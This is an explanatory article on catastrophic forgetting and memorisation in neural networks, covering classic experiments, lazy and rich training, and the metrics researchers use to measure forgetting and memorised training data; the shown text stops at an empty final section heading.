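# Explaining catastrophic forgetting and memorisation in deep neural networks that keep learning

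## Neural networks, continual learning, and the two effects to be explained

Continual learning means training one neural network on a sequence of tasks or data distributions, with little or no access to the earlier data. Its central difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on later tasks causes a large, fast loss of performance on earlier ones. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the effect in 1989 in a very small network. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) note in *The Importance of Being Lazy* that it also occurs in large language models when their training data shift strongly.

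Similar networks can also memorise, which means storing information about a particular training example that the rest of the data would not have supplied. The clearest case is a randomly chosen label. Forgetting and memorisation are an odd combination, for reasons that are easier to see after a look at how training works.

### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. The results, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer. The last layer produces the output, for instance one score for each kind of object the photograph might show. The layers in between represent features, which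 are patterns in the input such as an edge or a texture. Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the space of a layer's activations.

Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples, and gradient descent lowers that number in small steps. With weights *w* and loss *L*, one step is

*w* ← *w* − η ∇*L*(*w*)

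where the gradient ∇*L*(*w*) gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch.

The rule contains no term for anything outside *L*. If *L* covers only the current task, each step changes whichever weights reduce the error on that task, regardless of whether other tasks depend on them. A model with two weights shows the consequence. Its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and both weights start at zero. Task A consists of one example, in which the input (1, 1) should give 1. Gradient descent on the squared error raises both weights equally and stops at (0.5, 0.5). The model is then trained on task B alone, where the input (1, 0) should give 0. Only *w*₁ affects that output, so training lowers *w*₁ to 0 and leaves *w*₂ at 0.5.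 The model's output on task A drops from 1 to 0.5. The weights (0, 1) would have solved both tasks, and training on the two examples in alternation finds them.

Real networks have the same arrangement on a vast scale, with one set of weights serving every input. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of work, traced both the networks' useful ability to generalise and their forgetting to these shared weights. Early researchers knew that new training would disturb old knowledge, but some expected the damage to be mild. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), Geoffrey Hinton and his co-authors speculated in 1986 that the effects on old tasks of the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out.

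### Lazy and rich training

Networks differ in how far their features move during training, and much of the theory of forgetting depends on the difference. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, analysed networks that reach almost zero training loss while their weights hardly change. Their starting point is the straight-line approximation of the network around its initial weights *w*₀:

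*h̄*(*w*) = *h*(*w*₀) + *Dh*(*w*₀)(*w* − *w*₀)

Here *h*(*w*) is the function that the network computes, and *Dh*(*w*₀) contains its first derivatives, which measure how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. Any smooth network follows this approximation for the first few training steps. In lazy training, the network follows it until the end, so its internal features stay close to their random initial values and training in effect fits a linear model on those features. In rich training, the network stops following the approximation and relearns its features to suit the task.

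The scale of the output largely decides which of these happens. Suppose the output is zero at the start and a designer multiplies it by a large factor α. A tiny movement of the weights is then enough to reach the right answers, and over a tiny movement the straight-line approximation holds. Over any fixed stretch of training, Chizat and colleagues proved, the distance that the weights travel shrinks in proportion to 1/α. For the squared loss they also give a condition that is sufficient for laziness,

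‖*h*(*w*₀) − *y*\*‖ · ‖*D*²*h*(*w*₀)‖ / ‖*Dh*(*w*₀)‖² ≪ 1

in which *y*\* is the target and *D*²*h* measures how quickly the first derivatives themselves change. Put roughly, the network is lazy if it can cover the distance to the target before its derivatives have had time to alter.

Lazy networks appeal to theorists because linear models are well understood, but they represent networks used in practice less well. In experiments by Chizat and colleagues, standard image networks performed worse as they became lazy. Graldi and colleagues applied the lazy-rich distinction to continual learning, using a single parameter, γ₀, that runs from lazy (near 0) to rich (at 1). They found that strong feature learning helps on a task sequence only when the tasks are very similar. The two-way split is a simplification. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) argues that features can change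 in many ways, some of them harmful.

### Task sequences and the three usual settings

In the standard set-up, a network trains on task 1 until it performs well, then on task 2 without the data from task 1, and so on. Researchers often make such a sequence by splitting an existing dataset. For example, MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, becomes five tasks of two digits each. Some studies instead let one task change gradually into the next.

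The same sequence can pose quite different problems, depending on what the network has to go on when somebody tests it. van de Ven and colleagues distinguish three settings, here applied to the split digits:

| Setting | What the network has at test time | What it must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | The input, and which task it belongs to | Which of that task's two digits it is, such as 0 or 1 |
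| Domain-incremental | The input only; the question is the same in every task | Whether the digit is even or odd |
| Class-incremental | The input only; each task has brought new classes | Which of all ten digits it is |

Learning the piano and then the violin is task-incremental, since the player always knows which instrument is at hand. Learning to drive in sunshine and then in snow is domain-incremental. When the task is known, a designer can avoid forgetting by training a separate network for each task. *Three types of incremental learning* therefore points out that the challenge in this setting is to share what the tasks have in common. In the class-incremental setting, the network must also tell apart classes that it never saw together. Because of these differences, readers can learn little from a forgetting score unless they know which setting it came from.

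### The addition experiment of 1989

McCloskey and Cohen taught a network to add. *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) describes the network as having 28 input units, a middle layer of 50 units and 24 output units, with 2,600 connections between the layers. Twelve input units stood for each of the two digits in a sum, and four for the arithmetical operation. Each digit switched on three neighbouring units, so digits one apart, such as 1 and 2, shared two of their three units, and the inputs for 1 + 5 and 2 + 5 were nearly the same.

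The network first learned the 17 sums that involve a one (1 + 1 to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) without error, then trained on the 17 sums that involve a two. After one pass through the twos, accuracy on the ones had dropped from 100% to 57%, and after a second pass to 30%. French reports that it fell to 20% within the first five passes, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. When McCloskey and Cohen instead mixed all the problems from the start, the same network learned them, so it had enough capacity for both sets.

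The word "catastrophic" comes from a comparison with people. McCloskey and Cohen also modelled an older experiment in which volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. The network forgot the first list abruptly, whereas the volunteers had forgotten it gradually.

A year later Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, tested a range of multilayer networks on standard memory tasks, in which items arrive one after another. The networks again quickly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. He also found that, as the networks learned more, they did not steadily improve at telling studied items from unstudied ones, and in some cases they got worse. Ratcliff tried several modifications, including a network with prior knowledge, but none solved the two problems.

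Hetherington and Seidenberg were less alarmed. They rebuilt the addition network and reproduced the collapse. On average over five runs, the number of correct ones sums fell from 16 out of 16 to 8.6 after one epoch on the twos, and to 2.8 after five. But when they then trained the network on ones and threes together, accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 97.5% within five epochs. That recovery is weaker evidence of retained learning than it seems, because the threes, which were new to the network, improved about as fast over those first epochs. Over 25 epochs, however, the threes clearly lagged behind, which suggests that some trace of the ones had survived in the weights. Hetherington and Seidenberg attributed much of the forgetting to the rigid schedule of training on one block after another. French reports that later work found cases of deeper forgetting.

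### Stability against plasticity

These experiments are an extreme case of the stability-plasticity dilemma, which any learning system faces. A system must be plastic enough to learn new information and stable enough to retain what it has already learned. Freezing every weight gives perfect stability but prevents learning, while unrestricted gradient descent on the newest data causes the catastrophic forgetting reported in 1989.

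Most remedies increase stability but require more memory or computation, or reduce plasticity. Replay mixes stored or generated examples of earlier tasks into later training, so the loss covers both old and new tasks. Weight protection adds a penalty to the loss for changing weights that mattered to earlier tasks. Added capacity gives separate units or weights to new material, as in some early networks that assigned unfamiliar inputs to unused nodes.

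Two other failures resemble forgetting. One is loss of plasticity, in which a network trained on a long sequence of tasks can become worse at learning new ones, whether or not it still performs the old ones. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated a substantial loss in 2023, and van de Ven and colleagues cite loss of plasticity as a reason why preventing forgetting alone would not solve continual learning.

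The other concerns chatbots. A language model works from its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. A long conversation can outgrow this window, and the text that no longer fits is missing from the input. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI publication Transformer, stresses that developers freeze a frontier model's weights once they deploy it; even a chatbot that seems to remember its user is consulting saved notes. Losing the start of a conversation therefore involves no training, and the user can restore the missing text by pasting it back in.

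### Networks that fit random labels

Evidence for the second effect, memorisation, comes from an experiment that did not involve a sequence of tasks. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, with a random one. A picture of a ship might now be labelled "frog", and no rule connected pictures with labels. They then trained ordinary image networks on the relabelled photographs without changing the training settings.

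An Inception network, a well-known image-recognition design, with about 1.6 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the randomly labelled training images. It scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing among ten categories yields. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, it reached 100% on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. Random labels slowed training by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a far larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network reproduced 95.20% of roughly a million random labels, and Zhang and colleagues thought some tuning would probably have raised this to 100%. Networks also fitted labels attached to pure noise instead of photographs. However, AlexNet, an older image network, failed to converge on random labels when the researchers used weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

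They also proved that a two-layer network with only 2*n* + *d* weights can reproduce any labels on *n* examples of *d* numbers each. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist. The surprising experimental result is that gradient descent finds such weights so readily in real networks.

Most discussion of the result has concerned generalisation. Classical theory predicts that a model that can fit anything will do badly on new data, yet these networks do well on new data when the labels are real. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) restates this tension. The result matters for the study of forgetting because it shows that networks can store individual labels. A random label cannot be inferred from the other examples, so a network that reproduces it must have recorded it in its weights. This record can also affect later learning. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With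 Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training on random labels can help or hurt subsequent training on new images, and attributes the harm to later layers that have become too specialised.

### The puzzle

Gradient descent can write a million arbitrary facts into a network, but it can also destroy 17 regular ones within fifteen passes through new data. Repetition explains part of this difference. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, every image appeared in every epoch with the same random label, so the loss kept penalising errors on all of them. In the addition experiment, the ones sums did not appear again once training on the new data began. The small network had enough capacity for the sums, since it could learn them when they were mixed together.

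This explains why nothing protected the old sums. It does not explain why performance on them collapsed so quickly, which was unforeseen in 1986, when the hope was that small changes would cancel out. Nor does it explain the trace that seems to have remained after the collapse. It also leaves open whether arbitrary facts are more fragile than facts that follow a rule. The random-label results cannot settle this, because Zhang and colleagues tested the labels right after the network had learned them, without first training it on something else.

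## How to measure forgetting

When a network's score on an old task collapses, the knowledge may be gone, or it may remain in the weights in a form that the output no longer uses. The addition network of 1989 raised this second possibility, because retraining revealed a trace of the sums it had lost. Measures of forgetting differ in how well they can distinguish these cases. The simplest compare test scores over time, while more demanding ones use individual answers, internal activations or the network's response to further training.

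### Accuracy before and after

Most studies start from a table of accuracies. Each time the network finishes a task, the researchers test it on all the tasks so far and write *R*(*i*, *j*) for its accuracy on task *j* after training on tasks 1 to *i*. Suppose that a network learns three tasks and scores as follows, in per cent:

| After training on | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
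| Task 1 | 95 | – |
| Task 2 | 96 | 93 |
| Task 3 | 60 | 75 |

Task 3 itself does not count, because no training followed it. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, defined backward transfer as the final accuracy minus the accuracy just after learning, averaged over the earlier tasks. With *T* tasks,

backward transfer = 1/(*T* − 1) · Σⱼ [*R*(*T*, *j*) − *R*(*j*, *j*)]

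In the example this is [(60 − 95) + (75 − 93)] / 2 = −26.5. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, instead measured the fall from the best earlier accuracy:

average forgetting = 1/(*T* − 1) · Σⱼ [max *R*(*i*, *j*) − *R*(*T*, *j*)], with the maximum over all *i* < *T*

This gives [(96 − 60) + (93 − 75)] / 2 = 27. The half-point difference from backward transfer comes from task 1, which gained a point while the network learned task 2 and later lost it. Backward transfer doesn't count the loss of that temporary gain, and Chaudhry and colleagues used peak accuracy so that their measure would. Average forgetting is therefore never smaller than backward transfer with its sign reversed.

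Neither number measures how fast the network forgot, although speed is part of what "catastrophic" means. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest testing more often than once per task. At the extreme, testing after every training example turns each column of the table into a learning curve.

Anyone comparing published figures has to check which formula each paper used. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a study of malware classification, defines backward transfer as an average over every pair of an earlier and a later task, which would give −17.3 for the table above. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) reports average forgetting and "negative backward transfer", which is the original measure with its sign reversed, or +26.5 here.

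The evaluation setting can affect measured forgetting more than the choice of formula does. For plain sequential training on CIFAR10, *A Unified and General Framework for Continual Learning* (2024) reports a backward transfer of −96 points in the class-incremental setting, but only −46 when the network is told which task each image belongs to. *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) criticises average forgetting for counting ordinary confusion between similar classes as forgetting. A network that learned dogs first and wolves later may label some dogs as wolves, but so may a network that learned both together. Comparing the first network with one trained on all the classes at once shows how much of the confusion is due to the sequence.

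A model can forget little and still learn poorly. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained on 20 versions of MNIST, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. One of their baselines gave every task its own small network, so its backward transfer was zero by construction, but its average accuracy after one pass through the data was only 56%. Their own method, which stores old examples and blocks updates that would raise the loss on them, reached 86%. For this reason, Chaudhry and colleagues measure forgetting alongside intransigence, the inability to learn new tasks. To measure intransigence, they train a reference model on all the data together and subtract the continual learner's accuracy on the new task from the reference model's.

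In *Forget Forgetting*, Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) found this trade-off in replay. They split the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into ten tasks and varied the number of stored examples. With more stored examples, the networks forgot less but became worse at learning new tasks. Resetting the weights before each task made the training data easier to fit, so the difficulty came from the weights left by earlier training, not from the data.

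### Single answers that turn from right to wrong

Averages also let gains cancel losses. That may be harmless when the test items are interchangeable pictures of the same digits, but not when they are facts. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that knowing one American president does not make up for forgetting another. They ask a model the same questions before and after a stage of training, then count the answers that change from right to wrong (losses) and from wrong to right (gains). They call the gains alone "backward transfer", a narrower sense than the one above. Accuracy changes by gains minus losses, so it stays the same if a model loses a tenth of its correct answers and gains as many others.

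Counting in this way can misclassify failed lucky guesses as forgetting. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses on the other 40%. A quarter of the guesses succeed, so its accuracy is 70%. If the model draws new guesses the next time it takes the test, three quarters of the lucky ones fail, and 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 7.5% of all answers turn from right to wrong, even though the model has forgotten nothing. An equal share turns from wrong to right, so its accuracy is still 70%.

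Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of these chance losses. They calculate it from the number of options *k* and the accuracies before and after training:

chance losses = (1 − *a*_before)/(*k* − 1) × (1 − *a*_after)

The first factor is the share of lucky guesses, 10% in the example, and the second is the share of wrong answers afterwards, 30%. Their product is 3%, so the correction removes 3 of the 7.5 points and leaves 4.5 points of apparent forgetting. The correction is too small because lucky guesses occur only on questions that the model does not know, where a new guess fails 75% of the time, not 30%. The formula would be right if the questions the model knows after training were independent of those it knew before, which is implausible for two versions of one model. If the model's knowledge stays the same, the chance losses are (1 − *a*)/*k*, which gives the full 7.5%. A more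 direct control would be to run the unchanged model twice and count how many answers flip.

The study covers nearly 30 pairs of models, each consisting of a starting model and a further-trained version. All are open models from 2024 and 2025. The questions come from 12 public benchmarks on subjects such as science, law, logic and common sense. This selection gives the chance-adjusted results as percentages of all questions:

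| Starting model | Further training | Known before | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | On code (Coder) | 60.4 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | On mathematics (Math) | 60.4 | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | To follow instructions | 58.6 | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | To follow instructions | 54.5 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | On reasoning (QwQ) | 72.3 | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | On reasoning about code (Nemotron) | 62.4 | 17.7 | 6.7 |

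In the Llama row, training changed more than a fifth of the answers, but an average would hide this because the model's overall score rose by only 0.6 points. Llama lost 25.3 points on questions about sport and films and gained 19.3 on mathematics. In the Qwen2.5 family, the loss from instruction training fell from 8.5 points at 3 billion weights to 6.7 at 32 billion.

Harmon and colleagues conclude that common training pipelines cause low to moderate forgetting, less than earlier work on continual learning had led them to expect. The true losses may be even smaller. By a rough calculation that assumes every test question has four options, answers that changed only because the model guessed again, and that the correction did not remove, could account for nearly 5 of the 8.2 points that Qwen2.5 7B lost in instruction training.

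Guessing cannot explain a loss of 17.7 points, but answer format might explain part of it. The Nemotron models often put their answers inside Python code, where the scoring program could miss them. The Coder models also seemed to forget a great deal when given a chat-style prompt, but much less when the prompt contained a few worked examples. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that when a right answer turns wrong, the test may have failed to draw out knowledge that the model still has.

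### What the activations still hold

A linear probe bypasses the network's own output. Davari and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, used probes to define representation forgetting. They freeze the network after the old task, fit a linear classifier to its activations using that task's training data, and record the classifier's accuracy on the task's test data. After the network learns a new task, they fit and test a second classifier on the same data. Representation forgetting is the drop in accuracy from the first classifier to the second.

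Measuring forgetting from a network's output and measuring it with a probe can give opposite results. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) examined deliberate unlearning, in which developers try to remove a chosen class from a trained network. Several methods cut the network's accuracy on that class to zero, yet a probe could still identify the class well from the activations.

Such a result needs a control, because the probe itself learns from labelled examples of the old task. Features a network learned for other classes may be enough to separate the old ones. The fair comparison is with a network that never trained on the old task, so *Erased, but Not Gone* also probes retrained networks. It treats probing as a useful but incomplete check on what a network retains.

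A low probe score can mislead too. In *Lost or Hidden?* (2026), probe accuracy on a first task dropped after the network learned a second one, but a linear translation of the features restored most of it. This can happen when an experimenter keeps the old probe after the features have changed. A newly fitted probe, like the second classifier of Davari and colleagues, can absorb a linear change by itself, but it still misses information that only a non-linear readout could extract. The later section on erased and unreachable knowledge covers why knowledge might survive where the output cannot reach it.

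### How fast the network relearns

Another way to measure forgetting is to retrain the network on an old task. If it relearns the task in fewer steps than it first needed, something useful may have survived in its weights, even if a linear probe cannot find it. Psychologists call this reduction "savings".

Savings do not measure how much has survived. In the two-weight model of the previous section, training on task B halved the output on task A from 1 to 0.5. Suppose that each step of training on A removes 20% of the remaining error. The model needs 21 steps to come within 0.01 of the target if it starts from zero, and 18 if it starts from 0.5, so the saving is only 14% even though half of the output survived.

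Researchers should also compare the speed of relearning with the speed of learning new material of similar difficulty from the same weights, because earlier training may speed up all related learning. In the retraining test by Hetherington and Seidenberg, the sums involving a three served as this comparison. Loss of plasticity can make a network relearn an old task slowly even if it retains much of that task. The test also changes the weights, so researchers should run it on a copy of the network.

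### Forgetting as a loss of self-consistency

The measures so far all require testing the learner on an old task. In *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) propose a definition that needs no old task and applies to any system that learns. Data sampled from a learner's own predictions about future data contain nothing new to it. They argue that if training on such data still changes the learner's predictions on average, the update has destroyed information the learner already had.

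For example, a Bayesian learner starts out considering every possible bias of a coin equally likely. After seeing two heads and one tail, it gives heads a probability of 60%. One more head would raise this to 66.7%, and one more tail would lower it to 50%. If we simulate the next flip from the learner's own forecast, heads come up 60% of the time, so the average new forecast is 0.6 × 66.7% + 0.4 × 50% = 60%, the same as before. A cruder learner that starts from the same 60% but jumps to 90% after any head and to 10% after any tail would average 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58%, because each jump discards the earlier flips.

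In general, let *q* be the learner's predictive distribution before the test, and let *q*\*ₖ be the average of its predictive distributions after *k* updates on simulated data. The learner is self-consistent if the two are equal. Its propensity to forget at time *t* is the distance between them,

Γₖ(*t*) = *D*(*q* ‖ *q*\*ₖ)

where *D* is a suitable divergence. For classifiers Sanati and colleagues use the KL divergence, which returns in a later section as a predictor of forgetting in fine-tuning.

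They prove that exact Bayesian updating always gives Γₖ(*t*) = 0. Bayes' rule multiplies the learner's belief in each hypothesis by the probability of the new data under that hypothesis, then divides by the overall probability the learner gave those data. Averaging over data simulated from the learner's own predictions multiplies by the same overall probability, so the two factors cancel and leave the original predictions. Induction extends the result from one update to any number. The proof holds even if the learner's model of the world is wrong, but the updating must be exact. In a small regression example with four observations, the exact Bayesian learner reached the same result whatever the order of the observations, whereas gradient descent and a standard approximation to Bayesian updating did not.

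To estimate the measure for a neural network, Sanati and colleagues made 1,000 copies of the network and gave each copy 40 updates on labels sampled from its own predictions. They then compared the copies' average prediction with the original prediction. Most of their experiments used toy problems. In a small network that learned two tasks in sequence, the measure rose sharply when the task switched. It was also above zero in networks whose task never changed. On CIFAR10, convolutional networks forgot more than simpler networks by this measure but classified images better.

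In a regression task, the settings with the least forgetting did not give the fastest training. Sanati and colleagues infer that a moderate amount of forgetting helps a network to learn. The evidence is indirect, because each setting they varied, such as batch size or network size, also affects training in other ways. The experiments therefore do not show that forgetting caused the faster training.

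They also use the definition to explain why generative models deteriorate when they train on their own output, and they call this explanation tautological. Such training carries out the simulated test for real, so any resulting change counts as forgetting. This argument has a gap, because self-consistency concerns the average over many simulated runs. In the coin example, even the exact Bayesian learner's prediction moves in any single run, to 66.7% or to 50%. A single model that drifts when trained on its own output has therefore not necessarily violated self-consistency.

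The definition leaves out several things that a study of continual learning usually needs:

- A learner that never updates scores a perfect zero, as Sanati and colleagues note, so the measure must be read together with some measure of learning.
- The simulated test estimates a tendency to forget at one moment. It does not identify which task or fact the network lost through training on real data.
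- Only behaviour counts. Swapping a classifier's output labels registers as forgetting even though the weights are intact, so the measure cannot separate erased knowledge from unreachable knowledge.
- The values depend on the domain, which rules out comparing, say, a regression score with an image-classification score.

The amount of computation is another obstacle. With the settings above, a single measurement takes 40,000 extra updates, which is feasible for a network with ten hidden units but not for a large language model.

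### Choosing a measure

The right measure of forgetting depends on the claim being tested. An accuracy table is enough to show that a network performs worse on an old task. Showing that later training erased the knowledge also requires evidence from probes or relearning, and even these tests may miss knowledge that remains in the network.

| Question | Measure | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| How far has performance on old tasks dropped? | Average forgetting from the peak, or backward transfer from the score just after learning | The full accuracy table, the setting and the accuracy on new tasks |
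| Which facts did a language model lose? | Answers that turn from right to wrong | Flips between two runs of the unchanged model, and results under several prompts |
| Do the features still separate the old classes? | A newly fitted linear probe | The same probe on a network that never learned the task |
| Did the old training leave a usable trace? | Speed of relearning | Speed on new material of similar difficulty, from the same weights |
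| Does a learning rule lose information even when the task stays the same? | Propensity to forget | How well the learner takes in new data |

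## How to measure memorisation, and when it happens

To measure whether a network memorised a training example, researchers have to estimate how well it would have done on that example without training on it. A correct answer is not proof of memorisation, because the network may have been able to work out the answer from the other examples. Estimating this is easy for random labels, since a network that has not seen the label can only guess, but harder for real photographs and text. The four common measures use different methods to do it.

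### Training with and without the example

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed the most direct comparison. Train a network many times on a whole dataset, then many times on the same dataset with example *i* left out. The label memorisation score of that example is

mem(*i*) = Pr[correct on *i*, trained with *i*] − Pr[correct on *i*, trained without *i*]

The probabilities reflect the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. If networks give a photograph its label 98% of the time after training on it, and 12% of the time after training without it, the score is 0.98 − 0.12 = 0.86. Feldman suggests calling a label memorised when its score passes a fixed value such as 0.5. An ordinary picture of a cat scores near zero, because a network that has seen other cats labels it correctly without having trained on it. A mislabelled picture can score very high,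 because an answer counts as correct if it matches the dataset's label, even when that label is wrong.

Feldman also shows that the average score, over many possible datasets, equals the average gap between training and test accuracy. For the Inception network described earlier, this implies an average score of roughly 0.9 on random labels and 0.14 on true ones. Some of the network's training accuracy therefore came from memorisation even with true labels.

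Measuring memorisation by leaving out one example at a time would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. Each example was then missing from the training data of about 30% of the networks, so a single batch of runs could score every example. This still took 2,000 runs for ImageNet and 4,000 for CIFAR-100. A survey by Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, describes substitutes that need less computation. One tracks whether the network gets an example right during a single training run, and it correlates at 0.85 with a score that needs repeated retraining.

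As a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang trained a network once on all the data, froze its features and retrained only the last layer on each subset. This completely failed to detect the memorised examples. The examples left out of each subset had already shaped the frozen features, so the failure suggests that most of the memorisation takes place before the last layer.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. The counterfactual memorisation of a document is the average share of its tokens (words or pieces of words) that models predict correctly after training on it, minus the share for models trained without it. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 models of about 112 million weights, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. A news item printed in capitals scored 0.65 and a report of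 a school suspension 0.28. A stock-market notice written from a template scored only 0.04, because the collection contained nearly identical notices.

That last result shows that a low score doesn't rule out memorisation. If a text occurs a hundred times, removing one copy changes almost nothing, so every copy gets a low score even if the model can recite the text. The hardest documents also score low, but because the models failed to learn them even when trained on them. Finally, both scores describe a training procedure, whereas people often want to know what one finished model has stored, and retraining a frontier language model 400 times is infeasible.

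### Making a language model repeat its training text

Measuring verbatim extraction requires only one trained model and some of its training text. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a string extractable with *k* tokens of context if it follows a *k*-token prompt in the training data and the model reproduces it exactly when given that prompt. The model must always choose the most likely next token. In their experiments, the string was 50 tokens long, about 25 English words.

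This test can err in both directions. A capable model may correctly continue a list of numbers that it has never seen, and it may also hold a text that this particular prompt fails to bring out. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tackle the first error by giving the model matching text from after its training cut-off. They tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the cut-off and 5,000 from after it:

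| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced | False-positive rate, from unseen passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At 10 tokens, ordinary prediction could account for about 24% of the apparent extractions (1.84/7.54). At 50 tokens the share is about 5%, which is an overestimate because the one supposedly unseen passage it is based on turned out to have been in the training data in some form.

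An exact match is a yes-or-no test, so Cooper and colleagues also calculated the probability that the model would generate each passage. The probabilities of the unseen passages determine the threshold for memorisation. For example, to accept a false-positive rate of 1% with 5,000 unseen passages, one counts a training passage as memorised only if its probability is higher than that of the 50th-highest unseen passage. This rate is guaranteed only if the model was not trained on the unseen passages and they otherwise resemble the training passages.

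The second error, missing text that the model has memorised, can be very large. Cooper and colleagues compared a book in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with a later book by the same author, after removing any old material that the later book quoted. They found that 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* lay in passages more probable under the model than anything in the later book, but only 12.3% lay in passages that the model would almost certainly reproduce word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some memorised passages had probabilities so low that generating one would take longer than the age of the universe. The comparison uses one control book for each training book, so unlike the Wikipedia test it has no known false-positive rate. Even so, the gap between 68.5% and 12.3% is a reason not to treat a failed extraction as evidence that the model hasn't memorised a passage.

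### Counting bits

The fourth measure asks how much information a model has stored in total. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used the link between prediction and compression. Recording which of *V* equally likely options occurred takes log₂ *V* bits. A model that gives the right option probability *p* reduces this to −log₂ *p* bits. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapt the measure to random labels and write the total saving as

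memorised bits = Σᵢ (log₂ *V* + log₂ *p*ᵢ)

A token chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048 carries 11 bits. If a trained model gives the right token a probability of one half, only 1 bit is missing, so the model has memorised 10 bits.

Random tokens follow no pattern, so the entire saving in bits is memorisation. With real text, much of the saving comes from general patterns in the language. Morris and colleagues therefore distinguish "unintended memorisation", which is information about the particular dataset, from generalisation, which is information about the process that produced the data. As before, separating the two requires estimating how well a model could predict the text without having seen it. A total in bits also does not show which texts the model has memorised or whether anyone could extract them.

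To find out how much a model can memorise, Morris and colleagues trained models on increasing amounts of random data until the memorised total stopped growing. It levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (another word for a weight). This figure is based on averages of 3.51 bits for models that stored each weight in 16 bits and 3.83 for models that used 32, so doubling the space for each weight raised the capacity by only 9%. The version of the paper for the 2026 ICML conference, retitled *How much can language models memorize?*, gives the same figure of 3.6.

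Song and Ye got a much lower number with the same approach, about 0.785 bits per parameter. They used small two-layer transformers (the network design behind GPT and most other language models), and each network was trained to memorise one random label for every four-token input. Neither study shows whether the gap comes mainly from the network, the data or the training. The 3.6 bits are best read as a measurement of GPT-style models trained in one way, and another training method might fit more into the same weights.

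If the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter held at larger sizes, a model with a billion parameters could store 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. A random sequence of 64 tokens at 11 bits each takes up 704 bits, so the model could hold about 5.1 million such sequences. At Song and Ye's rate it would hold 1.1 million. Both numbers are extrapolations. Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, the largest a fiftieth of the size assumed here.

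A model needs fewer bits to memorise ordinary text than random tokens. Carlini and colleagues estimate that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, memorised at least 1% of its 825-gigabyte training set, or about 8 gigabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, GPT-J could store only 2.7 gigabytes. The two estimates are compatible because a model needs to store a repeated passage only once and needs few bits for words it could have predicted anyway.

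Researchers also disagree about extraction and bits as measures of memorisation. According to Cooper and colleagues, Morris and colleagues are among those who consider extraction unreliable evidence of memorisation, because models can complete text that was not in their training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that this work did not account for near-copies of the "unseen" text in the training data, and that a comparison with matched text controls for any remaining predictability. Their Wikipedia figures partly support both sides, because the objection has force for 10-token matches but very little for 50-token ones.

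### Whether the pattern or the noise comes first

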